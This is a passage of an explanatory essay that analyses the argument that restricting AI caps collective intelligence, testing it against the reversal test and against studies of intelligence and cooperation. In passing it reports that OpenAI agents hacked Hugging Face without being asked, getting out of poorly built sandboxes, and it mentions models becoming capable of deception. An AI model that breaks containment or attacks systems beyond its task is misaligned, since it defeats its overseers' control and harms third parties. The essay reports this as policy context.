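# Whether restricting AI caps collective intelligence: the optimist argument and how to judge it

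## What is being argued over, and the terms it needs

People who oppose slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that intelligence gave people vaccines and reliable harvests. Because AI adds to the intelligence people can draw on, they say, restricting it leaves humanity less able to solve its problems than it could have been. This is the optimist argument. A voter or legislator considering an actual bill may have to decide whether limiting AI would keep humanity less intelligent than it could be.

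People on every side use the words in that question loosely. "AI" can mean a spam filter or a system that writes software for days, and "limiting" can mean a reporting requirement or a permanent ban. The answer may depend on which meanings are used.

The argument is about collective intelligence, which is the ability of a group, up to humanity as a whole, to solve problems together, including with its tools and institutions. For example, no single engineer could design and build an airliner, but a manufacturer can, with its suppliers, its test records and the safety authorities that check its work. In this sense, humanity can become more intelligent even if no individual brain changes.

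### What a frontier system is and how one comes about

A frontier system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the computers and software that run it. A program built for one job, such as reading X-rays, doesn't count, however good it is. The systems that qualify change within months. In June 2026 they included Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended both for several weeks to comply with US export controls.

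AI developers need ideas, data and computing power. The ideas are designs for neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers), methods for training them, and a great deal of engineering know-how. Some of this is in published papers and some is secret. The data is mostly text and computer code, which the developers' software cuts into fragments of a few letters each. The computing power comes from halls of specialised chips that run for weeks or months.

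Training turns these ingredients into a model. The adjustable numbers start out random. The software takes a passage, hides the next fragment, has the network compute a prediction, and shifts every number slightly to make the right fragment more probable. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. A later stage uses tasks instead of passages. The model produces a proof or a program, a person or an automatic checker scores the result, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

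The first stage takes about six computing operations per adjustable number for each fragment of data, according to a common rule of thumb. A network with 100 billion adjustable numbers, trained on 10 trillion fragments, therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Lawmakers sometimes use a figure of this kind, called a compute threshold, to define which models a rule covers.

Training produces the model weights, the final values of all those numbers. The weights are stored as a file, so whoever has them can copy them and run the model without repeating the training. Some developers publish their weights, making the model an open-weight model, which anyone may download, run and alter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned the US Congress in 2023 that nobody can monitor or take back a model once its weights are public (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval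 Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*).

Weights do nothing until someone loads them onto chips. Many copies of one set can run at once, and developers connect these copies to tools such as a web browser so that they can carry out long tasks as "agents". In July 2026 a swarm of agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to attack it. The agents could do this only because they were running and could reach the network.

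Developers now also use running copies of a model to help build the next one, a loop usually called recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) dates a drastic acceleration of AI to roughly the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to this loop. Much of the present dispute is about how fast people should let the loop proceed.

### Pacing, halting and regulating

Pacing means slowing how quickly frontier systems become more capable, without setting a final limit. One example is a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a new model to build the next one. Amodei suggested this in November, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of a column from the news site Axios.

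Halting means stopping the development of AI beyond some level of capability, for a time or indefinitely. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently halt the development of artificial superintelligence. Their bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

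Regulating means setting legal duties on how people build, test, release or use AI, whether or not those duties affect speed. One example is a duty to report serious incidents to the state. Several American states already have safety laws for frontier AI. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three of these laws called the recent hacking by AI agents a "warning shot".

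Pacing, halting and regulating have different effects on C(t), the capability of the best system at time t. Suppose that at full speed developers would reach some level of capability in two years. If they pace themselves to half speed, the slope of C falls and they reach that level in four. If governments impose a halt below that level, nobody reaches it while the halt holds. Only a halt is literally a cap, because it sets a ceiling L, so that C(t) ≤ L for as long as the halt lasts. Regulating changes what people must do, which may or may not change C. A reporting duty, for example, may leave the two years unchanged.

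Actual proposals mix the three. Sanders and Casar would also stop work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules, which is a temporary halt. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying such a system, which is regulation. Amodei wants both new legal duties and slower progress, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

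The word "pause" causes some confusion because journalists also use it for Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait. A wait that ends on a set date and recurs with each new model slows progress without capping it, so it counts as pacing. A stop that lasts until someone meets a condition is a halt, even if its proponents expect it to be short.

Two more terms appear mainly in the case for limits. Dual-use knowledge is knowledge that people can use either to help or to cause serious harm. For example, the maker of widely used software can use the details of a flaw to fix it, and a thief can use the same details to exploit it. An irreversible loss is one that later effort cannot repair. People can rebuild a city after a fire, but human extinction, the extreme case, would leave nobody to rebuild.

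### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

Support for pacing now comes from inside the companies. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and by August the count had passed 1,300 (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the tools that pacing would require, but did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The chief executives went further in September, when the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, which Berkowitz (2026) called startling in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On November 30, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind again asked for limits. Others want a halt, including Sanders, Casar, the AI company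 employees who endorsed their bill, and more than 50,000 people who have signed an open letter for a moratorium on superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk (AI Safety Newsletter).

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and has since founded the company AMI Labs, opposes pacing. In June he compared the US block on foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to banning the printing press (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). David Sacks, a White House adviser, thinks that safety is the developers' own job and that fear of AI "is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). President Trump rejects a slowdown, as does Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advises developers to "run as fast as you can" (Slashdot, 2026, *Anthropic Commits to Independent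 AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*). Some of Amodei's critics don't object to limits themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself.

### Two arguments that people often make beside it

Much of what these opponents say against pacing is separate from the optimist argument. They repeatedly make two other arguments, and each needs its own evidence.

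LeCun often argues that current AI is too weak to be dangerous. In Seoul on October 12, he called an AI takeover science fiction, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said that current systems are not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software development, they only reproduce knowledge people have already built up.

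This is a claim about what today's models can do, so evidence about those models can overturn it. LeCun's exception for software is already a large one, because the agents used their software skills against Hugging Face. He said of that incident, in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents did what people had asked of them and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He may be right about the sandboxes, but their poor design doesn't show that the agents are weak, and leaks matter more as agents become more capable.

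Amodei thinks the too-weak argument used to be sound but no longer holds. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time.

Even if LeCun is right that current models mostly reproduce existing knowledge, that would not establish the optimist argument. Such models may be harmless, but they may also add little to collective intelligence, in which case limiting them would do little to reduce it. LeCun could reply that bringing old knowledge to more people is itself a gain, and that he expects more from a different kind of system. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) describes these systems, the "world models" that AMI Labs is developing to predict the consequences of actions. But both replies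 are about benefits, and the weakness of current AI does not support them.

The reverse combination is just as possible. Someone can believe that AI is very dangerous and still accept the optimist argument because they expect more good than harm. Amodei accepts part of this view. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he takes the risk of losing control of it seriously. He disagrees with the optimists about what would be lost and gained by slowing down.

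Trump relies on the race argument that China will catch up if the United States slows down. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI, wins". This argument is about who leads, while the optimist argument is about how much intelligence humanity has in total. Two imagined cases show the difference.

In one case, the United States and China slow down equally under a treaty that each can verify. Neither loses its place, so someone who cares only about the race has no reason to object, but the whole loss that the optimists fear remains. In the other case, American developers stop alone while Chinese developers continue and publish their models' weights for anyone to use. Humanity then loses much less, but an American who cares about the race has the most reason to worry.

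The race argument could be sound even if more AI were bad for everybody. John Strand, who owns a computer security company, told TechRadar that the moment resembles the atomic arms race. A government in an arms race can have good reason to keep up while wishing that the weapons did not exist.

Believing in the race also doesn't settle whether to pace AI development. Amodei holds that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he also calls for a slowdown. He wants the United States to keep its export controls while seeking coordination with China on safety. His position depends on whether such coordination is feasible, and the first signs were poor. Beijing dismissed the September appeals as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook".

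A speaker may use all of these arguments at once. We can separate them by asking what would change the speaker's mind. Someone who would accept a slowdown if China verifiably joined it is making the race argument. Someone who would accept one after a convincing demonstration of dangerous capability is arguing that AI is too weak to be dangerous. Someone who would still object in both cases, because people would still wait longer for cures, is relying on the optimist argument.

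## Stating the optimist argument so that it can be tested

People who would object to a slowdown even if China joined it, and even after a convincing demonstration of danger, believe that humanity needs more intelligence and that AI supplies it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. More intelligence makes things better (the value premise).
2. AI systems add to humanity's collective intelligence (the contribution premise).
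3. A restriction on AI holds collective intelligence below what it would otherwise be (the restriction premise).

Therefore, restricting AI does harm.

To reach the conclusion, optimists must also assume, though they seldom say so, that a restriction changes nothing important except intelligence. Write V for how well things go, I for collective intelligence, and S for everything else that a restriction might change, such as the chance of a serious accident. If the premises are true, a restriction lowers I, and lowering I while S stays the same lowers V. But the restriction may also change S. Suppose a law makes a developer spend a month securing its computers before it releases a model that helps chemists design drugs. The three premises cover the month the chemists lose, but not the benefit of denying thieves the chance to copy the model's weights.

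"Does harm" can therefore mean that a restriction has some bad effects, or that it leaves people worse off than no restriction would. The premises directly support the first, weaker claim. Supporting the second also requires comparing those bad effects with whatever the restriction prevents.

### Why optimists value intelligence

The boldest version of the value premise comes from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "intelligence makes everything better." He had made the case for this four months earlier in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). The essay argues that smarter people do better in almost every activity, from school and work to health and raising children, and that people built civilisation by applying their intelligence to science, medicine, energy and the arts. Andreessen concludes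 that because AI can augment that intelligence, it can improve everything that intelligence has improved before.

Andreessen's firm still promotes the manifesto, and in January 2026 it reissued an interview about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. He also has money at stake, since AI is central to many of the startups he invests in, as Guzman (2023) pointed out when the first essay appeared. This interest is a reason to check his claims, but it doesn't refute them. Andreessen accuses his opponents of profiting from fear, but he likewise says that attacking their motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve an answer.

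In *The World Needs More Intelligence*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI online, asks, "Are we better off with more, or less, intelligence in the world?" He answers "more", partly for an economic reason. Skilled doctors and patient tutors are expensive because raising and training a knowledgeable person costs a great deal, and AI could make that kind of help cheap for everyone.

In LeCun's version of the argument, human intelligence limits human progress, so a technology that amplifies it removes the limit, according to remarks collected in Talan's *The AI ally* (2025). He still held this view in February 2026, when he said at an AI summit in India that machines would eventually surpass people in every domain, but that the more interesting prospect was "an amplifier for human intelligence" that speeds up progress (transcript in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026)).

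The most general foundation for the optimist argument is the physicist David Deutsch's principle of optimism, which holds that all evils come from insufficient knowledge. On this view, a disease kills people because nobody has yet found out how to cure it, and somebody could find a cure unless a law of nature forbids one. Andreessen lists Deutsch among the "patron saints" of his movement.

Deutsch claims that for every evil there is some knowledge that would end it. It doesn't follow that every addition to knowledge reduces evil. A laboratory could learn how to make a virus more contagious years before anyone learns how to make the vaccine, and Deutsch's principle would still be true. The principle also doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the right knowledge in time. In the passage that Andreessen quotes, Deutsch calls the future "open, not predetermined" and says that everyone is responsible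 for what it holds. A person could take that as a reason to hurry or to be careful.

### "Always" and "on the whole"

"Intelligence makes everything better", taken literally, covers every case, so a single counterexample refutes it, such as a fraudster who becomes more intelligent and robs more pensioners.

The optimists themselves supply counterexamples. Ng grants that people can use intelligence for "nefarious purposes", and he says that jobs, the sharing of wealth and the prevention of evil uses still need attention. LeCun, in the remarks that Talan collected, says AI will do good "as long as it is used wisely". Andreessen accepts that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes. He discusses five commonly cited risks of AI, rejects four and accepts the last, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile states to cause harm.

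So it is fairer to read the value premise as a claim about what is true on the whole. The example of the fraudster doesn't refute this version, because it is about a total. But supporting it takes more than a list of good things, since someone has to count both the successes and the failures and estimate their sizes. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, complained that anything looks great if its defender lists the successes and never mentions the failures.

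The weaker premise also gives less support to the conclusion, because the value premise can be true even when a restriction does good. Suppose AI creates 100 new abilities. Ninety-nine each bring one unit of benefit, and the last does 50 units of damage. The total is 99 − 50 = 49, so more intelligence is good on the whole. But a regulator who could identify and block the harmful ability would raise the total to 99.

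A clumsier regulator might block the harmful ability and 60 of the useful ones. That leaves 39 units, fewer than the 49 without any restriction, so the optimists would be right. The restriction breaks even if it blocks 50 useful abilities. The value premise is true in both cases, and the outcome depends on how accurately the regulator chooses.

LeCun's proviso about wisdom is also ambiguous. If wisdom is part of intelligence, then more intelligence brings more wisdom and the proviso is met automatically. If wisdom is something separate, such as restraint or concern for other people, AI could increase people's abilities much faster than it improves their choices. Someone who relies on LeCun's version has to say which of these they believe.

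### Good in itself or good for something

Most of the optimists value intelligence as a means of solving problems. Ng wants it to help with climate change, medical advice and schooling. Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" and expects it to prevent deaths from car crashes and pandemics. On this view, extra intelligence is valuable only to the extent that it helps people solve problems.

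People can also value intelligence for its own sake. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) argues that people value understanding beyond what it contributes to survival. It describes an imaginary tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans with much smaller brains, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe might foresee better tools but could hardly foresee poetry, music or humour, which many people would count among the best things that intelligence made possible.

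If understanding is good in itself, any restriction that reduces it causes a loss, even if it delays no cure. This supports the optimist argument, most strongly when a person does the understanding. A student who grasps a proof with an AI tutor's help has gained something good in itself. A correct proof that nobody reads may be useful one day, but it adds to nobody's understanding, unless the machine itself has experiences that matter. The intrinsic argument therefore gives more support to AI that teaches people than to AI that works without them.

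### Whose intelligence

Andreessen uses "intelligence" for individuals, societies and machines, and in the manifesto he also calls the market economy "a form of intelligence". The Free Market Futurist, a blog sympathetic to him, notes that he means the human mind, which the economist Julian Simon called "the ultimate resource", but also has high hopes for artificial intelligence. He uses the word this broadly on purpose, because he thinks all of these reinforce one another. However, evidence about one of them may not carry over to the others.

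Benefits to clever individuals do not always carry over to groups. Clever people tend to earn more, but part of what they gain is an advantage over others. The ethicist Søren Holm, whom Bostrom and Ord quote, argued that a boost to intelligence raises a person's social status only while other people lack it, and asked what would happen to the status of Oxford and Cambridge if everyone could attend. Bostrom and Ord reply that diseases need cures and scientific questions need answers, however many people are clever. Holm is right about benefits that depend on rank, such as being top of the class, and Bostrom and Ord are right about benefits that everyone can share, such as a vaccine. The value premise depends on shared benefits, so statistics about the salaries of clever individuals give it limited support.

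Whether the argument extends from people to machines depends on how the two work together. LeCun told his audience in India that everyone will manage a staff of intelligent machines. The staff might be smarter than their manager, he said, but politicians and professors already benefit from working with people smarter than themselves. This explains how AI could add to collective intelligence, but it assumes, as LeCun openly states, that the machines will "do our bidding". A brilliant employee who ignores instructions may add nothing to what the manager can achieve. The contribution premise therefore depends on whether AI will follow instructions, which is part of the dispute about controlling it.

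The definition of intelligence can affect which premise is harder to establish. Ng defines intelligence as the ability to apply skills and knowledge "to make good decisions". If "good" means good for everyone, the value premise becomes true almost by definition, but the contribution premise becomes much harder to establish, because an AI system that helps a thief plan a burglary has added no intelligence in this sense. LeCun defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills very quickly, and those skills can include burglary. His definition makes it easier to show that a machine has intelligence but harder to show that more intelligence is good. An optimist can use either definition, as long as it stays the same throughout the argument.

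If today's AI systems mostly reproduce existing knowledge, as LeCun thinks, they may have little intelligence by his own definition and still amplify the intelligence of the people who use them, as a library does. The contribution premise can be true whether or not the systems are intelligent, because it is about what the group can do with them.

### What a restriction restricts

Pacing limits how fast AI improves, and halting limits how capable it may become. A restriction can also limit who has access. While Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended, the models stayed as capable as before, but their users could not reach them.

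These restrictions reduce collective intelligence by different amounts. Suppose AI adds a steady amount b to collective intelligence each year. A single delay of d years leaves humanity b × d below where it would have been, and the gap stays that size while growth is steady. The gap closes if growth later levels off and widens if growth speeds up. A permanent limit on AI capability opens a gap when AI would have passed the limit, and that gap grows for as long as AI would have kept improving. The loss from an access rule depends on which people it shuts out and what they would have done with access.

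Andreessen moves between these meanings within two sentences. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", which is about the rate. He then describes deaths that could have been prevented by AI that "was prevented from existing" as a form of murder, which fits a ban much better than a delay. He could answer that a delay is no different from a ban for a patient who dies before the cure arrives. That is true, and it is the optimists' most serious objection to pacing. But a ban would also deny the cure to every later patient.

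The optimists also disagree about how much AI will add to growth each year. LeCun says that economists who study technological revolutions expect AI to raise productivity, the wealth produced per hour of work, by about 0.6 percent a year. He calls this "actually quite big", and it would compound to roughly 6 percent over ten years. At that rate, a one-year delay would leave productivity about 0.6 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Andreessen expects an "intelligence takeoff" and growth "with no upper bound", which would make the same delay far more harmful. So two people can accept all three premises and still disagree about whether a restriction would do a little harm or an enormous amount.

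### Why a narrow limit can look like an attack on progress

Most proposals to restrict AI apply to a small number of systems, and their supporters often say that they want faster progress everywhere else. Many optimists don't believe that such a restriction would stay narrow. One way to understand them is to suppose that society has a single dial for progress, which sets how many forms, committees and vetoes people face in every field, whether they are building houses, power stations or AI models. If so, a person who asks for care with AI is in practice also asking for fewer houses and slower medicine, whatever they intend.

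Some optimist writing fits this picture closely. Andreessen's manifesto describes a six-decade campaign against technology under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "de-growth". He treats these ideas as one enemy, although the people who worry about extinction are mostly not the people who want a smaller economy, and the two groups have different aims. From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress* tells a single story of stagnation in nuclear power, drug discovery and high-speed transport, in which regulation traps inventors.

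Andreessen also explains why different restrictions on AI might tighten together. He draws on the economists' story of "Baptists" and "bootleggers", two groups that favoured the prohibition of alcohol in the United States. The Baptists were sincere reformers, and the bootleggers were smugglers who made money from the ban. In his account, Baptists make the moral case for new rules and bootleggers shape those rules, which end up protecting established companies from competitors. He adds that once officials have a framework for restricting one thing, pressure groups always demand that they restrict more.

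If he is right that AI's abilities can only be raised or lowered together, no rule can leave most of the useful ones alone, so the general premise applies to every restriction. In the example of the 100 abilities, a targeted rule could do good only because it did so.

But whether there is a single dial is a political question that people can check case by case. Andreessen himself notes that nearly every society bans child pornography and incitement to violence. These limits have a clear boundary, and he does not suggest lifting them. He fears what officials add afterwards. That fear is a good reason to ask what would stop the rules in any AI bill from spreading, but it only weakly supports assuming that nothing could. The idea of a single dial also gives people who worry about AI a reason to defend building and research in other fields, because they have more to lose than most if the public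 comes to see caution about AI as hostility to progress.

### The reversal test

The best philosophical support for Ng's question comes from an article in which Bostrom and Ord discuss human intelligence rather than AI. They considered a medically safe and affordable way to raise it. Many people thought the consequences would still be bad. Bostrom and Ord suspected these people of status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs.

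They had evidence that this bias is common. In one study, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who already had very reliable service, 60.2 percent chose to keep it, and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of the customers with the less reliable service, 58.3 percent chose to keep it, and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable service. Many people in both groups apparently preferred their service because they already had it.

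The reversal test is a way to find out whether the same thing is happening in an argument. It has four steps:

1. Take a change in some quantity that people believe would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask them about a change in the same quantity in the opposite direction.
3. If they think that would be bad too, ask them to explain why the present amount is better than either a little more or a little less.
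4. If they can't, suspect status quo bias.

The argument can be shown on a graph, with the quantity on the horizontal axis and how good the consequences are on the vertical axis. Most points on a wavy line are on a slope, where a small change in one direction would improve the consequences, and only a few are peaks. It would be a coincidence if the world were at a peak, so anyone who believes it is should give a reason.

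There can be such a reason. Bostrom and Ord accept that evolution has probably brought the human heart close to the best size for the body. They also say that making everyone four inches taller might bring no net benefit, because people have built doors, clothes and cars for their current heights.

The test works well at first when applied to Ng's question. Ng offers only two answers, more intelligence or less, and hardly anyone wants less. Nobody proposes, for example, to close the universities or put lead in the drinking water. But a critic may choose an answer that Ng leaves out, which is about as much as we have now. The reversal test is aimed at that answer. A critic who thinks that both less and more intelligence would be bad should be able to explain why the amount humanity happens to have in December 2026 is the right one, and a critic who can't has reason to doubt that answer.

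Supporters of pacing can reply that they aren't defending the present rate of AI development as ideal, because they think it is too fast and slower would be better. Bostrom and Ord discuss a similar case. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because it gives parents too much control over their children, and he seems to think that parents already have too much. Bostrom and Ord conclude that his view may pass the reversal test. Optimists who want AI to go faster also pass, so the test can't decide between them and the supporters of pacing.

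The test is harder to pass for someone who wants a permanent halt at today's level of capability, because that person has to explain why today's level is the peak. The Sanders and Casar bill contains the start of an answer, because it sets its limit by what a system could do, such as disempower humanity, rather than by what exists now.

Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that other considerations can defeat the test. The transition itself may cause losses. The metric system is better than the American one, but the United States might still lose more by switching than it would gain. They answer that people exaggerate such losses, since a society bears them once and keeps the benefits permanently. A society that could be better off may also refuse to change because of risk, if it can't tell whether the change would bring a small improvement or a large loss. They reply that uncertainty also includes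 unexpected gains, and that greater intelligence could protect people from dangers such as pandemics. They agree, though, that keeping things as they are is better when the expected losses outweigh the expected gains.

Bostrom and Ord also warn, in a footnote, that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a long stretch of the line is more likely to contain a peak than a short one. The test therefore supports small increases in intelligence and energy much more strongly than it supports Andreessen's goal of driving both "to infinity".

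LeCun's view of intelligence causes a different problem. The test applies to a quantity that can go up or down, but he says that intelligence is a collection of qualities without a single scale. Bostrom and Ord don't assume that intelligence is one thing either, and they suggest applying their reasoning to particular abilities. For AI, the answer then depends on the ability. Few people want AI to be worse at designing medicines, but many would happily accept AI that is worse at breaking into computer networks. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that defenders of the status quo can meet its burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked.

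Bostrom and Ord's stronger version, the double reversal test, is meant to deal with risk and transition costs. They imagine that a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's brain, and that a safe gene therapy can permanently make up the loss. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will make everyone cleverer than before. If it seems absurd to add new poison to prevent this, then higher intelligence is worth having, and the therapy would have been a good idea even without the poison.

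A similar story for AI might begin with an ageing population that has fewer and fewer scientists. AI makes up for the missing researchers, and later a larger young generation arrives. Most people would probably oppose switching off the AI to bring science back down to its old level. But Bostrom and Ord assumed that their therapy was safe. Someone who fears losing control of AI could refuse it at the start of the story, or want to switch it off at the end, without any bias toward the status quo. The double reversal test can show that people want more intelligence from a safe source, but the two sides disagree about whether frontier AI is one.

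### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) tried to measure which kind of premise divides the two sides. It used 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026, which are long interviews, many with scientists and technologists. Two language models separately broke down what the guests said about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third model combined the results. The models labelled each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. They also filled in premises that speakers had left unsaid, which were missing from about three quarters of the arguments. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them.

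The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 82 percent of the pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent. For those pairs, the researchers used the models to look for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often it occurs |
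|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The two sides mostly disagreed about how AI will develop and what will result. They disagreed much less than expected about the present state of the world, and somewhat less than expected about what is good. The analysis could have missed a conflict of values, because podcast guests are not a random sample and speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer 42.5 percent of the value judgements. But Koçak and colleagues point to an earlier project in which opposing experts argued with one another for months, and it also found that moral disagreement was not the main cause.

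This matters for the value premise, which is mostly a causal claim, though it sounds like a moral principle. The claim is that better things happen when people have more intelligence available. The podcast guests disagreed most about claims of this kind, and evidence can count for or against them.

Koçak and colleagues also compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do today. LeCun expects AI to become more capable gradually and defences to improve alongside it, as spam filters did with spam. Yampolskiy expects systems that rewrite themselves and thinks people would get no second chance after a failure.

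## Checking whether more intelligence makes things better

If the value premise is a claim about causes, people can check it against what happened when societies gained intelligence or knowledge and when someone withheld knowledge. Evidence about individuals is the easiest to find and to misread.

### From clever people to clever societies

Andreessen said in a conference talk, summarised in TeamDay's *Marc Andreessen*, that intelligence is "0.4 correlated to basically everything", including schooling, careers, income, life satisfaction and non-violence.

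A correlation of 0 would mean that test scores don't help predict an outcome, and a correlation of 1 would mean that they predict it perfectly. At 0.4, someone who scores higher than 84 percent of people on an intelligence test will, on average, do better than about 66 percent of them in life. Statisticians square the correlation to find how much of the difference between people the scores account for. Here that is 0.16, or 16 percent, which leaves 84 percent unexplained. Andreessen mistakenly subtracted the correlation from 1 instead and said that 0.6 was unexplained.

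His 0.4 is a reasonable average of quite different results. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2007) pooled studies that tested people's intelligence and then followed them for years. Intelligence had a correlation of about 0.56 with education, 0.43 with job status and only 0.20 with income.

Andreessen used the number to argue that a superintelligent AI would not rule the world, because intelligence alone doesn't bring success. Correcting his arithmetic helps that argument, but it makes his other claim, that intelligence makes everything better, harder to support with the same number. If intelligence explains so little of success, a smarter society isn't guaranteed to flourish either.

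A correlation across individuals doesn't show what happens when everyone's intelligence rises. It can exaggerate the benefit to society because, as Holm pointed out, some of what clever people gain is only an advantage over others, or understate it by leaving out how clever people help everyone else, as a good doctor helps patients. Part of the correlation may come from family background, since prosperous parents can improve both their child's test scores and career.

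Iodised salt comes closer to a real test. A lack of iodine in pregnancy harms the baby's brain, and in 1924 American companies began selling iodised salt nationwide. *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency* (Feyrer, Politi and Weil, 2017) compared men born before and after the change, in places with little natural iodine and places with plenty. It inferred the men's abilities from the branch the army assigned them to in the Second World War, and estimated that iodine raised IQ by about 15 points in the quarter of the population that had lacked it most. *When It Rains It Pours* (Adhvaryu, Bednar, Molina and colleagues, 2020) made a similar comparison and found that iodine raised incomes by about 11 percent.

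In this case, large numbers of people in the same places became cleverer at once and ended up better off, as the value premise predicts. But Feyrer and his co-authors also found a large rise in deaths from thyroid disease, mostly among older people whose bodies had adapted to little iodine. The change was well worth making, but it caused these deaths because it came so quickly.

### Groups that score higher cooperate more, under some conditions

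The optimist argument depends on groups working better when their members are more intelligent. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested this with 792 university students in Britain. The students took tests on the first day and returned two days later to play games for money. In the main experiments, the researchers put students with high intelligence scores in one session and those with low scores in another. They did not tell the students how they had chosen the groups, and of about 100 students asked afterwards, only one or two guessed that it had to do with intelligence.

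One game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the other player 12. Defecting therefore always earns more in the current round. But after each round, the same pair had a 75 percent chance of playing another, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperated could expect 4 × 48 = 192 points each. A player who defected from the start, and faced defection in every later round, could expect 50 + 3 × 25 = 125.

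Both groups started out cooperating about equally often. As the students met new partners over 45 minutes, cooperation rose to 80 to 90 percent among the high scorers and stayed at about 40 percent among the low scorers, who earned less as a result.

The high scorers were no kinder than the low scorers. When Proto and colleagues asked the students whether they cooperated because it felt right or made them feel nice, the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. The groups differed largely in how consistently they carried out a plan. Low scorers more often defected just after both players had cooperated, giving up the long-run gain for two extra points. Psychologists use the term "goal neglect" for this kind of lapse, in which a person knows a rule but fails to apply it. In games where defecting brought no immediate gain, the groups cooperated about equally well.

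High scorers did not cooperate in all conditions either. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50 percent, cooperation was generally low in both groups, although it rose in one session of high scorers. The high scorers seem to have cooperated when it was likely to benefit them.

The sessions that mixed high and low scorers are more encouraging for the optimists. Cooperation rose over time among both. The sessions with only low scorers had a cooperation rate about 14 percent lower than the mixed ones, while the sessions with only high scorers did not differ significantly from them. So low scorers gained from having cleverer partners, apparently without making those partners worse off, which is the kind of shared benefit the value premise requires.

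A follow-up experiment by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues had a less encouraging result. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* reports that telling players about one another's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players trusted less able partners less. In another game, where the players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, the more intelligent ones tried to force the outcome they preferred. The abilities that had helped groups whose members thought of one another as equals became harmful once members knew who was cleverer. People who work with AI usually know that it may be cleverer than they are, so the follow-up may be more relevant than the first experiment. But both experiments used students playing for small sums, and neither made anyone more intelligent, since the researchers only changed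 who played with whom and what they knew.

### A benefit of AI that researchers have measured

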